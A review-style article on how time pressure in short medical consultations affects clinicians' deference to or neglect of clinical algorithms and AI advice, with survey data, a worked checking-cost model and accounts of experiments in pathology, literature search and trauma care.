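# Short consultations and clinical algorithms: time pressure, deference and professional autonomy

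## Short consultations, clinical algorithms and professional judgement

Clinicians in routine care make many of their decisions in short appointments, and software increasingly suggests what to decide. A clinical algorithm is any rule, score or model that turns patient data into a suggestion about care. The term covers both simple risk calculators and large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, which can read clinical notes and write advice in ordinary language. Clinical decision support is software that presents such suggestions to a clinician, often inside the patient record. The subject here is whether clinicians with little time to think about a suggestion follow it without checking, and how that affects their judgement, freedom to decide and accountability.

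An ordinary case shows the difficulty. A man of 64 sees his general practitioner (GP) in England about a sore knee. He has ten minutes and wants something stronger than paracetamol. Four minutes in, the GP opens the patient's record to write a prescription, and a box on the screen gives a 3% chance that he has an undiagnosed bowel cancer. The software calculated this from a low blood count and an entry for loose stools, neither of which he has mentioned. To check the figure, the GP would have to find out whether the low count is new, ask about bleeding and weight loss, examine his abdomen, and leave the knee for another day. Ordering the stool test that the box suggests takes a few clicks, and closing the box takes one.

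Haste can push clinicians to accept an algorithm's suggestion, which is a common worry, but it can just as easily push them to dismiss the alert. Either response might be right. For example, the alert may be based on an abnormal blood count that is years old and has a known cause, or on one that is the only early sign of a tumour.

### How long a consultation lasts

Many general practices in England still book appointments at ten-minute intervals, which have to cover record-keeping as well as seeing the patient. The British Medical Association's *Safe working in general practice in England guidance* notes that the national contract sets no appointment length, and the association strongly recommends moving to an average of 15 minutes.

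International comparisons usually start with *International variations in primary care physician consultation time* (Irving, Neves and colleagues, 2017), a review of more than 28 million consultations in 67 countries. Average length ranged from 48 seconds in Bangladesh to 22.5 minutes in Sweden, and was five minutes or less in 18 countries with about half the world's population. Both extremes rest on old data. The Bangladeshi figure dates from 1994, and a 2015 survey there found an average of two minutes. The Swedish figure comes from 48 consultations in 1992. The finding about very short consultations is better supported, since studies from 2013 to 2016 found averages of around two minutes in China, India and Pakistan. For the UK, the review used computer records of 13.4 million consultations in 2014, which averaged 9.2 minutes.

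Murphy, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Global health worker visit time variation*, updated the earlier evidence with 422 studies from 81 countries, nearly all published since 2017. Visits to general practitioners averaged 13.4 minutes. Across all kinds of health worker, visits averaged 21.5 minutes in high-income countries and 8.6 in low-income ones. More than 99% of the variation between results reflected real differences in the studies' settings or methods, so the averages do not describe any particular clinic.

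The newest figures for individual countries come from a survey of primary care doctors by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation. SSRS, the research firm that ran the survey, reports 10,895 respondents in ten countries between March and September 2025. *Ärztinnen und Ärzte in der Grundversorgung* (Dorn, 2026), an analysis for the Swiss government, gives how many minutes doctors said they had for a routine appointment and what share said they used AI.

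| Country | Minutes per routine appointment | Doctors using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 25.4 | 28.9 |
| United States | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Switzerland | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Canada | 18.9 | 42.8 |
| France | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| New Zealand | 17.8 | 50.7 |
| Australia | 16.7 | 29.7 |
| Netherlands | 13.8 | 41.8 |
| United Kingdom | 13.0 | 28.8 |
| Germany | 12.3 | 15.7 |

Appointment length and AI use are essentially unrelated in these figures. German doctors have the shortest appointments and use AI least, but Dutch appointments are only a minute and a half longer, and Dutch doctors use AI at over two and a half times the German rate. National averages cannot show what an individual doctor does when short of time, but they are evidence against the idea that lack of time alone drives doctors to use AI.

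Small differences in the table are not very reliable. Obsan (2026), the Swiss Health Observatory's full report on the survey, gives response rates of 7.2% in Germany and 5.6% in France. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners' *Patient experiences of general practice care* cites a different survey from the same year, in which Australian GPs said they typically spent 19.7 minutes with a patient, three minutes more than in the table. The British figure of 13 minutes also looks high. Irving and colleagues estimated that UK consultations were lengthening by 4.2 seconds a year. If that trend had continued from the 2014 records, consultations would have lasted about ten minutes in 2025.

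The length of a consultation does not measure time pressure, which means a limit tight enough that the clinician feels it and works differently. That pressure depends largely on how much work the clinician is supposed to fit in. Twenty minutes may be generous for a sore throat but far too short for a patient with six long-term conditions. Trials have not settled the separate question of whether longer visits leave patients better off.

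### The work that guidelines recommend

In *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022) estimated how long that work would take in the United States. They used a national health survey to build 1,000 imaginary patient lists, each of 2,500 adults. For every patient, they counted the preventive services and chronic-disease visits that American guidelines recommended in 2020, multiplied each by the time it takes, and added acute illness and paperwork. They calculated that a doctor working alone would need 26.7 hours a day: 14.1 for prevention, 7.2 for chronic disease, 2.2 for acute problems and 3.2 for documentation and messages.

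The figure comes from a simulation and does not describe any doctor's actual working day. More than ten of the 26.7 hours go on counselling, including 4.1 on obesity alone, because the trials that showed a benefit from such counselling used many sessions. If dietitians, counsellors, nurses and assistants take over whatever they are qualified to do, the doctor's share falls to 9.3 hours. The model assumes ten minutes per chronic condition per visit, and halving that time removes 3.6 hours from the solo doctor's day. Its estimates ranged from 4.5 hours for a small list with a great deal of help to 32 hours for a large list with no help. An earlier, similar calculation in *Family Physicians as Team Leaders* (2009) gave 21.7 hours.

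Although the exact total is uncertain, a doctor working without a team cannot do everything the guidelines recommend and must leave some of it out, whether by choice or by running out of time. Clinical algorithms may help doctors choose what to do, but they also add to the work. The cancer prompt in the knee consultation might help the GP choose well by picking out one patient in a crowded morning who needs attention today. It also adds a second task to the appointment, which leaves less time for other work.

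### How suggestions reach the clinician

Algorithms differ in how they arrive on the screen, and for a hurried clinician this may matter as much as how accurate they are.

Some clinical algorithms run only when a clinician chooses to use them. The classic example is the risk score. English GPs use one called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The GP opens the calculator, confirms details such as age, smoking and blood pressure, and gets a percentage. National guidance advises doctors to offer a cholesterol-lowering statin at 10% or above. Chatbots built on LLMs also run only on request. The clinician types a question and reads an answer in prose, which may include reasons and references and takes longer to read than a percentage. A clinician who is short of time can choose not to use either tool.

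Others interrupt the doctor. A prescribing alert appears when the doctor selects a drug that clashes with an allergy, a kidney result or another medicine, and the doctor usually has to respond before the prescription can go ahead. Automatic cancer prompts, like the one in the example, search the record for combinations of symptoms and test results and appear when the risk passes a threshold, whatever the patient came in for. LLM checkers, which are newer, read the note as the clinician writes it and comment if something seems wrong or missing. Their designers can make every comment interrupt the clinician, or only the serious ones, and show an unobtrusive coloured marker for the rest.

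A third design fills in a default. Prescribing software may enter a standard dose and duration as soon as the doctor picks a drug, and a hospital order form may arrive with blood tests already ticked. LLMs that draft a note or treatment plan from the conversation work the same way. In each case, the default applies unless somebody changes it. By contrast, it is often easiest to dismiss an interrupting alert or never open a calculator. A clinician short of time could therefore follow one algorithm and ignore another in the same appointment without having a particular opinion about either.

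### Accepting, ignoring and checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. The GP shows it if she orders the stool test because the box shows 3%, without checking whether the low blood count is new. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, training material for the National Health Service (NHS), defines it in much the same way and adds that time pressure or a lack of confidence in the task may be the cause. That suggestion, based on interviews and earlier literature, is a reasonable hypothesis, but it should be kept out of the definition so that it can be tested.

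The bias concerns how a clinician reaches a decision, and the decision may still turn out well. If the man does need the test, accepting the prompt unchecked has done him no harm. Researchers use separate words for the mistakes:

- A *commission error* is following advice that is wrong, as when a doctor signs a pre-filled dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys.
- An *omission error* is missing something because the software did not flag it, as when a GP thinks no further about a patient's weight loss because no cancer prompt has appeared.

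People interviewed for the Health Education England material were particularly worried about omission errors. They warned that staff under pressure might come to treat the absence of an AI flag as a sign of low risk, even when the tool is meant only to decide which scans a specialist reads first. Such errors are hard to study in a working clinic because no recommendation appears on the screen to be counted later as accepted or rejected.

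*Overreliance* is following advice that should have been rejected, as when a doctor stops a useful blood-pressure tablet because of an interaction warning that does not apply to the patient. *Underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring advice that should have been followed, as when a doctor dismisses a correct allergy warning after dismissing nine pointless ones. The doctor in the second example may have alert fatigue, which means paying less attention to warnings because there are too many or because too few are useful. Other clinicians underrely because they distrust software in general or because a suggestion contradicts what they already think.

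It is hard to judge in a clinic whether a doctor should have followed an algorithm's advice. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer to each case and can count how often participants followed bad advice or refused good advice, but in a clinic nobody knows the right answer at the time. A GP who examines a patient, finds that an old ulcer explains his blood count and closes the algorithm's prompt has used her judgement properly, even if a tumour is found a year later. Rates of agreement do not show whether doctors defer too much either, because a doctor who accepts 95% of suggestions may be checking every one and finding most of them sound.

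### Autonomy, accountability and liability

Professional autonomy is a clinician's freedom to decide on care by their own judgement, within professional standards. The sociology of the idea owes most to Eliot Freidson, an American who argued in *Profession of Medicine* (1970) that a profession differs from other occupations because it controls its own work. He distinguished the technical content of that work from its social and economic terms. He thought doctors could lose much of their control over pay and organisation and remain a profession, provided that outsiders did not judge and direct the medicine itself.

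For a clinician using an algorithm, freedom from managers and payers is different from freedom of judgement with the individual patient. Managers and payers influence how many patients a doctor sees, which treatments the system funds and which software the doctor uses. Judgement with the patient covers how the doctor interprets that person's symptoms and test results. A doctor can have plenty of one freedom and little of the other. The contract does not stop partners who own an English practice from lengthening their appointments, but a partner who keeps to ten minutes may have no time to think about the algorithm's prompt. A salaried doctor whose timetable is set by someone else may still weigh each suggestion carefully.

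Algorithms can reduce either freedom. An employer that makes doctors justify every departure from the software's advice is exercising managerial control, which doctors will generally notice and may object to. The other loss is harder to notice. If a GP gradually stops forming a view before she reads the prompt, she still has the right to overrule the software but no longer has grounds for doing so. In his essays of the 1980s, Freidson saw the profession dividing into an elite of doctors who set standards and a rank and file who work under them. An algorithm written by eminent physicians fits that pattern, because it leaves the profession in charge of the content of medicine but gives the individual doctor less say.

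Accountability is having to answer for a decision. A GP may have to explain a decision to the patient, her practice, a coroner or the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors. Liability is having to pay or be punished under the law for a decision. One often applies without the other. A doctor whose careless decision does no harm may have to account for it but owe no compensation. And in England a state-backed scheme has covered negligence claims from NHS general practice since 2019, so a doctor who has to explain a decision may not have to pay the compensation herself.

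A clinician who accepted a prompt without checking it can give few reasons for the decision beyond the fact that the prompt appeared. Some of those interviewed for Health Education England proposed recording the clinician's first opinion, the AI's output and the final decision, so that a reviewer could see who or what had changed the plan. They added that the recording would have to be as automatic as possible so that clinicians could focus on the decision rather than the paperwork.

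## Why lack of time could lead clinicians to follow an algorithm, or to ignore it

Psychology gives reasons for two opposite predictions about clinicians who are short of time. The *deference prediction* is that they will accept more of an algorithm's suggestions, right or wrong, because they don't have time to think carefully enough to disagree. The *neglect prediction* is that they will pay less attention to the suggestions, because reading and weighing them also takes time.

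### Time limits and felt pressure

Both predictions concern time pressure, which a time limit does not always produce. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, treat a time constraint as a deadline, which a person may meet comfortably. They compared three models of when a deadline starts to feel tight, based on the ratio of time available to time required, the gap between them in minutes, or that gap as a share of the time required. The third model fitted best in a study of 197 people, according to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A GP with 15 minutes of work for a ten-minute appointment and a psychiatrist with 65 minutes of work for a one-hour appointment are both five minutes short. That is a third of the time the GP needs but only 8% of the time the psychiatrist needs, so the psychiatrist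 should feel much less pressure.

How much time a clinician needs depends on what she thinks the work includes. If the GP in the knee consultation is content to accept or close the cancer prompt at once, her ten minutes may feel adequate. Clinicians who have stopped checking may therefore report little time pressure, which is a problem for surveys that ask about it. Experimenters can also create a feeling of time pressure directly. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a narrative review, describes a study that made physicians feel they were falling behind.

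### How haste could produce deference

*Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019) summarises experiments in which people under time pressure used fewer pieces of information, searched the alternatives less deeply and gave more weight to negative points. It also cites a study of 34 Greek GPs, who asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined patients less thoroughly when pressed for time.

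A clinician who lacks time to question a patient may rely on an algorithm's suggestion instead. If the GP had asked her patient about bleeding and weight loss, she could weigh his answers against the 3% cancer risk on the screen. Without those answers, the 3% is most of what she knows about his risk.

Researchers disagree about why people accept a machine's answer instead of looking for their own. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two explanations: people want to save mental effort, or they trust the software more than its record warrants. If people mainly want to save effort, time pressure should increase deference even among clinicians who have little trust in computers. If they trust the software too much, longer appointments will help less, because clinicians with time to spare would still defer.

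A further mechanism is anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People give too much weight to the first figure they meet, even an irrelevant one, and do not move far enough away from it. Moving away takes effort, so a person with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Researchers often measure the pull of a suggestion by the *weight of advice*, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define as follows:

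weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the GP would have put the man's risk of bowel cancer at 1%, but sees the software's estimate of 3% and settles on 2%. She has moved one of the two percentage points between her estimate and the software's, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

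People typically move about 0.3 of the way towards advice, but in one study of GPs assessing cancer risk with AI the average was 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the GPs' figure as moderate anchoring. They also note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, so the GPs could have been using the tool sensibly. It would be more suspicious if GPs gave the advice more weight when short of time, since the advice would be no better than before. But they could still have good reason to do so, because a rushed clinician's own estimate is probably worse than usual.

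### How haste could produce neglect

Clinicians often see the patient before the software makes a suggestion, and by then they may have settled on a diagnosis and be anchored to their own first impression. A student quoted in *Fourth-year medical students’ experiences of diagnostic consultations*, a study of simulated primary care, thought a patient was having panic attacks, felt he had no time to consider anything else and "just ploughed on with my one differential", the only diagnosis he had thought of. A correct suggestion from software might not have helped him if he had no time to take it in.

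Anchoring can therefore lead hurried clinicians either to follow an algorithm or to ignore it, depending on whether they see its advice before or after forming their own view. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews, cites research that fits this. People relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look at a case beforehand, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time to decide afterwards. The paper also warns that stress can make people reject correct solutions.

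Using advice takes time and effort. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite three American studies in which doctors left between 45% and 70% of their clinical questions unanswered, and lack of time was one of the main reasons they gave for not looking things up. Their later experiment, *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, supports this: a search engine for medical literature raised the share of correct answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure but only 10.3 under high. Overload that lasts for months may also make clinicians less likely to use advice. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automation complacency* that it causes anxiety and fatigue, and that tired people start to avoid anything that takes more effort.

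Clinicians who are short of time may ignore an algorithm even if they trust it. Some people turn against software after seeing it make mistakes, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. A better track record might restore their trust, but it would do little to change the behaviour of a doctor who closes the algorithm's pop-up because her next patient is waiting.

### The cost of checking

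*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias in people doing a single task. Engineers who study pilots and control-room staff had long believed that it occurred only when people had several tasks at once. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they shared high *verification complexity*, meaning that a person had to process a lot of information to check whether the software was right. The evidence is uneven, since few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a group working without automation. But it suggests that deference depends on how hard the advice is to check, as well as on how busy the person is.

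Some algorithmic suggestions can take much longer to check than others. A doctor can check an allergy warning in seconds if the allergy is listed on the same screen, but checking a cancer risk that a model has calculated from years of blood tests may take as long as assessing the patient from scratch.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people given an AI's answer decide whether to rely on it, verify it or do the task alone by weighing the effort each option takes against its benefits. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes. It did in harder ones, because following the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when explanations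 were easier to follow and when correct answers earned more money.

Maze players had to give an answer, whereas a GP can often drop the question. She can close a cancer prompt and return to the patient's knee problem, which takes the least effort if nothing goes wrong later. When checking a suggestion takes a lot of effort, clinicians could therefore defer to it or ignore it, depending on whether accepting or dismissing it takes less work.

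A prescribing experiment with 120 medical students supports the view that overload is only part of the explanation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues (2017) expected more automation bias when scenarios were complex or included interruptions, but found that neither made a difference. A later analysis found that students who missed errors had been under less mental strain than those who caught them, perhaps because they were not checking. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), from the same group, reported that students spent 34% of their task time reading drug references when they had no decision support, 18.2% when it gave correct alerts and 26.6% when its alerts were wrong. The experiment shows that software can reduce checking, but it did not vary how much time students had, so it does not show how haste would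 change the effect.

### Is it worth checking everything?

In a made-up example, a clinician receives 30 suggestions a day, and 5% of them, or 1.5 on average, are wrong. Checking a suggestion takes two minutes, and checks catch 80% of errors. Checking all 30 takes 60 minutes and catches an average of 1.2 errors, so the clinician spends 50 minutes, or the length of five ten-minute appointments, for each error caught.

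Now suppose that the software improves and only 1% of its suggestions are wrong. Checking still takes an hour a day but catches only 0.24 errors, roughly one every four working days. Each one now costs 250 minutes, or 25 appointments. In general:

minutes per error caught = minutes per check ÷ (share of suggestions that are wrong × share of errors a check catches)

Checking a tool becomes harder to justify as the tool improves. In this example, the improved tool with no checking lets through 0.3 errors a day, the same as the old tool with every suggestion checked. A clinician who stops checking after the upgrade is as safe as before and has an extra hour for patients.

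That conclusion holds only if the error rate is 1% and stays there. If the clinic's patients change, or a laboratory starts reporting a test in different units, the rate could return to 5%, and clinicians who have stopped checking wouldn't notice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes the danger that a usually reliable system will make a confident mistake on an unfamiliar kind of case and a busy clinician won't challenge it. The paper adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

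The example also treats every error as equally harmful and every check as equally good. Preventing a missed cancer might justify 250 minutes of a doctor's time, while preventing an unnecessary blood test does not justify even 50. Checks may also be less effective than the example assumes. In the prescribing experiment, when the software was wrong, 46% of students missed a prescribing error despite opening the reference that would have revealed it. If a check caught only half the errors, the 50 minutes in the example would become 80.

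Two changes would greatly reduce the checking time needed to catch each error. If the software displayed the evidence so clearly that a check took 30 seconds, the time per error caught with the 1% tool would fall from 250 minutes to about 63. The clinician could also check selectively. If ten of the original 30 suggestions contained 80% of the errors, and she could identify those ten, checking only them would take 20 minutes and catch nearly one error a day, or about 21 minutes per error. But identifying them requires some knowledge of where the software tends to fail, which many clinicians do not have.

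### When deference is reasonable

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when it reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable time. They count deference as automation bias only when there is contrary evidence that a person in that role could have recognised with proper effort. They call the bias weak when the person never looks at the evidence and strong when she looks but follows the machine anyway.

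Suppose the bowel cancer prompt is wrong because the patient's low blood count has a known, harmless cause. If a letter explaining this is one click away and the GP orders the test without reading the letter, she shows weak bias. If she reads it, sees that it explains the result and still orders the test only because the box shows 3%, she shows strong bias. If the letter is in another hospital's system and would take half an hour to obtain, she shows no bias by ordering the test, even though it is just as unnecessary.

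One objection is that strong bias may be rare or may not exist at all, because a person who drops a correct judgement may have had little confidence in it and good reason to trust the machine. The philosophers reply with the example of a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with an irregular income and defers to a scoring system, even though he knows its data include too few people like her. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. That seems right, but it makes strong bias hard to demonstrate in an experiment that records only participants' first and final answers.

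Defining automation bias to exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload creates a problem for studying short consultations. As appointments get shorter, more unchecked acceptance of the algorithm's advice stops counting as bias, even though patients are no safer. The broader definition, which applies regardless of why the clinician failed to check, is better for measuring the effects of time pressure. Whether a clinician who could not check is to blame is a separate question.

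### What to expect from alerts, calculators and defaults

The predictions differ with the way a suggestion reaches the clinician. The table shows what should happen as time gets shorter.

| Design | If haste produces deference | If haste produces neglect | If the cost of checking matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting alert | Clinicians accept more alerts, including wrong ones | Clinicians dismiss more alerts, including correct ones | Clinicians still handle alerts well if they can check them at a glance, and take the easiest way out of the rest |
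| On-request tool | Clinicians consult it more and adopt its answers | Clinicians consult it less | Clinicians consult it when that is quicker than working out the answer, and adopt answers that are slow to check |
| Pre-filled default | Clinicians leave more defaults unchanged | Clinicians leave more defaults unchanged | Clinicians correct obvious errors and miss those that they would have to look for |

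When a doctor signs a prescription with a pre-filled dose, the prescription doesn't show whether the doctor trusted the dose or never noticed it. Defaults may also be the riskiest design for a hurried clinician, since either behaviour lets a wrong dose through. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work that found automation bias to be particularly pronounced under time pressure and where the interface encourages people to accept a default without justifying it or checking independently.

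Alerts and on-request tools offer a fairer test, as long as researchers know which suggestions were right. If haste makes clinicians defer to the algorithm, they will follow more wrong advice and reject less good advice. If it makes them ignore the algorithm, they will do the reverse. They might also make both mistakes more often, which would mean that haste had made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Earlier research on people working with automation is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time limits increased reliance and another in which they reduced it.

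## Experiments that limit clinicians' time

To test whether time pressure changes how clinicians use an algorithm, researchers need to control how much time participants have and use cases with known answers. Few have done both with practising clinicians. The most direct test so far is the pathology experiment that Rosbach and colleagues published in March 2026.

### Ten seconds per image

Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Genetic tests on a tumour need a minimum amount of its DNA, and direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour and miss a mutation, which could lead to the wrong treatment. Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree.

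The participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage in 20 images, then judged the same 20 again two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds they had a ten-second countdown for half the images and no limit for the other half. The AI was a real cell-detection model, and its estimates were highly accurate for about half the images and considerably too high or too low for the rest.

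The main outcome was the number of *negative consultations*, in which a clinician changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice. A consultation counted as negative if the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of the 25% threshold and the clinician placed the sample on the correct side in the first round but on the wrong side in the second.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
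|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those consultations (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI made participants more accurate overall. Their average error was slightly smaller with the AI and a ten-second limit than with neither. The countdown increased their reliance on the AI (p = 0.017) but not the rate of negative consultations, which was about 7% in both conditions. When participants followed the AI to a wrong answer, their errors were larger under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

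The evidence for greater severity under time pressure is weak. It comes from only 19 cases in each condition, the errors varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. A rough calculation that treats the cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 4 points less error with time pressure to 21 points more. The finding about frequency is also imprecise, because with 280 decisions in each condition, the true effect of the countdown could plausibly be a rise or fall of about four percentage points. A rise from 7% to 11% would matter to patients.

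It is also unclear how many of the negative consultations the AI caused. All participants had the AI in the second round, so the experiment could not measure how often they would have changed a correct answer to a wrong one after looking at the image again without it. Judging cells by eye is unreliable enough that someone who estimates 23% at first might estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice.

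### How reliance can rise without more wrong decisions

It may seem odd that people relied more on a fallible AI without making more wrong decisions. The formula for the weight of advice shows how this can happen. Rearranged to give the final estimate, it is:

final estimate = first estimate + weight × (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a sample contains 15% tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 20%, which is on the correct side of the 25% threshold, and the AI estimates 40%. With the average weight in the unhurried condition, 0.48, the pathologist's final estimate would be 20 + 0.48 × 20 = 29.6%. With the average weight under the countdown, 0.54, it would be 30.8%. Both figures are above 25%, so each counts as one negative consultation, although the second is further from the truth. Any weight above 0.25 leads to the wrong decision here, and the average weight was already higher than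 that without the countdown.

The example explains why the count could stay the same, but not why the errors in negative consultations were so much larger under time pressure. The extra reliance adds only 1.2 points of error in the example, while the difference in the experiment was 8.4 points. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same experiment, reports that average reliance within the negative consultations was 0.58 without the limit and 0.65 with it. That rise of 0.07 could add 8.4 points of error only if the typical gap between the first estimate and the advice were 120 points, and the scale stops at 100. Most of the difference is therefore probably due to the two sets of 19 cases involving different images and different people.

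### Was the extra reliance a mistake?

Pathologists who are short of time may have good reason to give the AI more weight, because their own estimates get worse. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them is to give the advice this weight:

best weight = (own error)² ÷ ((own error)² + (advice error)²)

If the AI is exactly as accurate as an unhurried pathologist, with an average error of 13.6 points, the best weight for that pathologist to give the AI's estimate is 0.5. The countdown raised the average error without AI to 15.3 points, and with that error the formula gives a best weight of 0.56. Participants in the experiment increased the weight they gave the AI by the same amount, 0.06. The match depends partly on how accurate the AI is assumed to be, but an AI with an average error of ten points would still give an increase of about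 0.05. A pathologist using the AI sensibly could therefore have behaved much as these participants did.

In other fields, time pressure harms unaided judgement more, which would justify a larger shift towards relying on advice. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. The study compared the trainees with LLMs and did not let them use AI help, so it does not show whether they would have used it well.

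Less sensibly, the pathologists also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own, although they moved less far than when it was closer. Some of this was unavoidable, since they did not know which of the AI's estimates were bad, but Rosbach and colleagues think the pathologists probably recognised that some were unreliable and still could not disregard them.

Experience affected reliance on the AI about as much as time pressure did. The researchers sorted participants into four bands by years of practice, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. But in the second round, when they could see the AI's estimate, those who felt more confident had moved closer to it. How certain a clinician feels after seeing advice may therefore be a poor guide to whether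 she has checked it.

The experiment's measure of reliance can also record reliance where there was none. The averages of 0.48 and 0.54 come from a modified formula, which divides the size of a person's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. This gives the same result as the simple formula when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, but it ignores the direction of the change. If a pathologist estimates 20%, ignores an AI estimate of 40% and then estimates 14%, the simple formula gives −0.3 and the modified one gives 0.19. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, which could raise the average even if reliance on the AI did not increase.

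A separate statistical model estimated how strongly the first estimate and the AI's estimate each predicted the final one. It also suggested that participants relied more on the AI under the countdown, as the AI's influence rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and that of the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But the same pattern would appear if the countdown made first estimates less consistent, because they would then predict the final estimate less well even if the AI's influence had not changed. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed some participants to repeat the task without AI.

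### Searching the literature against the clock

An earlier experiment, *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, limited how long people could spend looking for evidence. Most of its 109 participants were final-year medical students, but 16 were doctors and eight were nurses. They first answered 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge, such as whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago can start nicotine replacement. Then they answered the same questions using a search engine for medical research, and the researchers randomly limited each search to three, six or nine minutes.

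As the previous section described, the search engine helped much less under high time pressure. Participants who felt pressed also changed right answers to wrong ones more often, and wrong answers to right ones less often. They seem to have become worse at telling useful evidence from misleading evidence, since neither deference nor neglect would explain both changes. However, they had to find and read research articles themselves, which is a different task from deciding whether to accept a ready-made suggestion.

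The effect of time is hard to isolate because the researchers assigned the limits at random but grouped the answers by whether participants said afterwards that they had had enough time. Someone who fails to find an answer in six minutes is more likely to say that six minutes was too short, so failure may have caused some of the reported pressure. In the first stage, before any search limit applied, participants got 31% of the questions right where they later reported high pressure and 36% where they later reported low pressure, which suggests that the high-pressure questions were slightly harder to begin with. Comparing the three-minute searches with the nine-minute ones would have avoided the problem.

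### Advice that arrives after the decision

Emergency teams treating injured patients have less time than almost any other clinicians. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested decision support with 35 clinicians, including surgeons and emergency doctors, from six American health systems. Each participant listened to 12 recorded handovers about injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The recordings lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had another 30 seconds to finish answering. In some cases they had no support, in others a screen summarised the findings as they came in, and in the rest the screen also showed recommendations once the recording ended. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

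The experiment shows how clinicians used advice when they had little time, but it cannot show the effect of the time limit itself, because every case had the same kind of limit. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support, while the summary alone made no clear difference. In a third of the decisions for which the software had a recommendation, however, the participant answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

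Participants who stayed long enough to see the recommendation seldom changed their minds. In 66 decisions, a correct recommendation appeared after the participant had chosen a wrong answer, and the participant switched to the right one in only 15. In 31 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared after a correct answer, and participants followed it in just two. They were much more likely to miss the benefit of good advice than to suffer from bad advice. Twelve of the 35 said they ignored the recommendations altogether.

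That pattern fits the neglect prediction, but haste may not explain it. People who have committed to an answer tend to accept less advice even when they have plenty of time. Participants ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions, so the limit may not have felt very tight to clinicians who do this work for a living.

### Experiments outside medicine

Researchers who study members of the public can recruit more people and vary time limits more freely. Their results do not apply directly to clinicians, who know the subject and are responsible for real patients, but do help explain why the clinical findings differ.

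The clearest increase in overreliance comes from an experiment with logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timer, while others saw the total time running down and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

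When the AI's suggestion appeared together with the puzzle, people without a timer followed 41% of its wrong or inferior suggestions, and people with one followed 59%. The timer made less difference in another group, who had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion. They followed 36% of the wrong or inferior suggestions without a timer and 44% with one.

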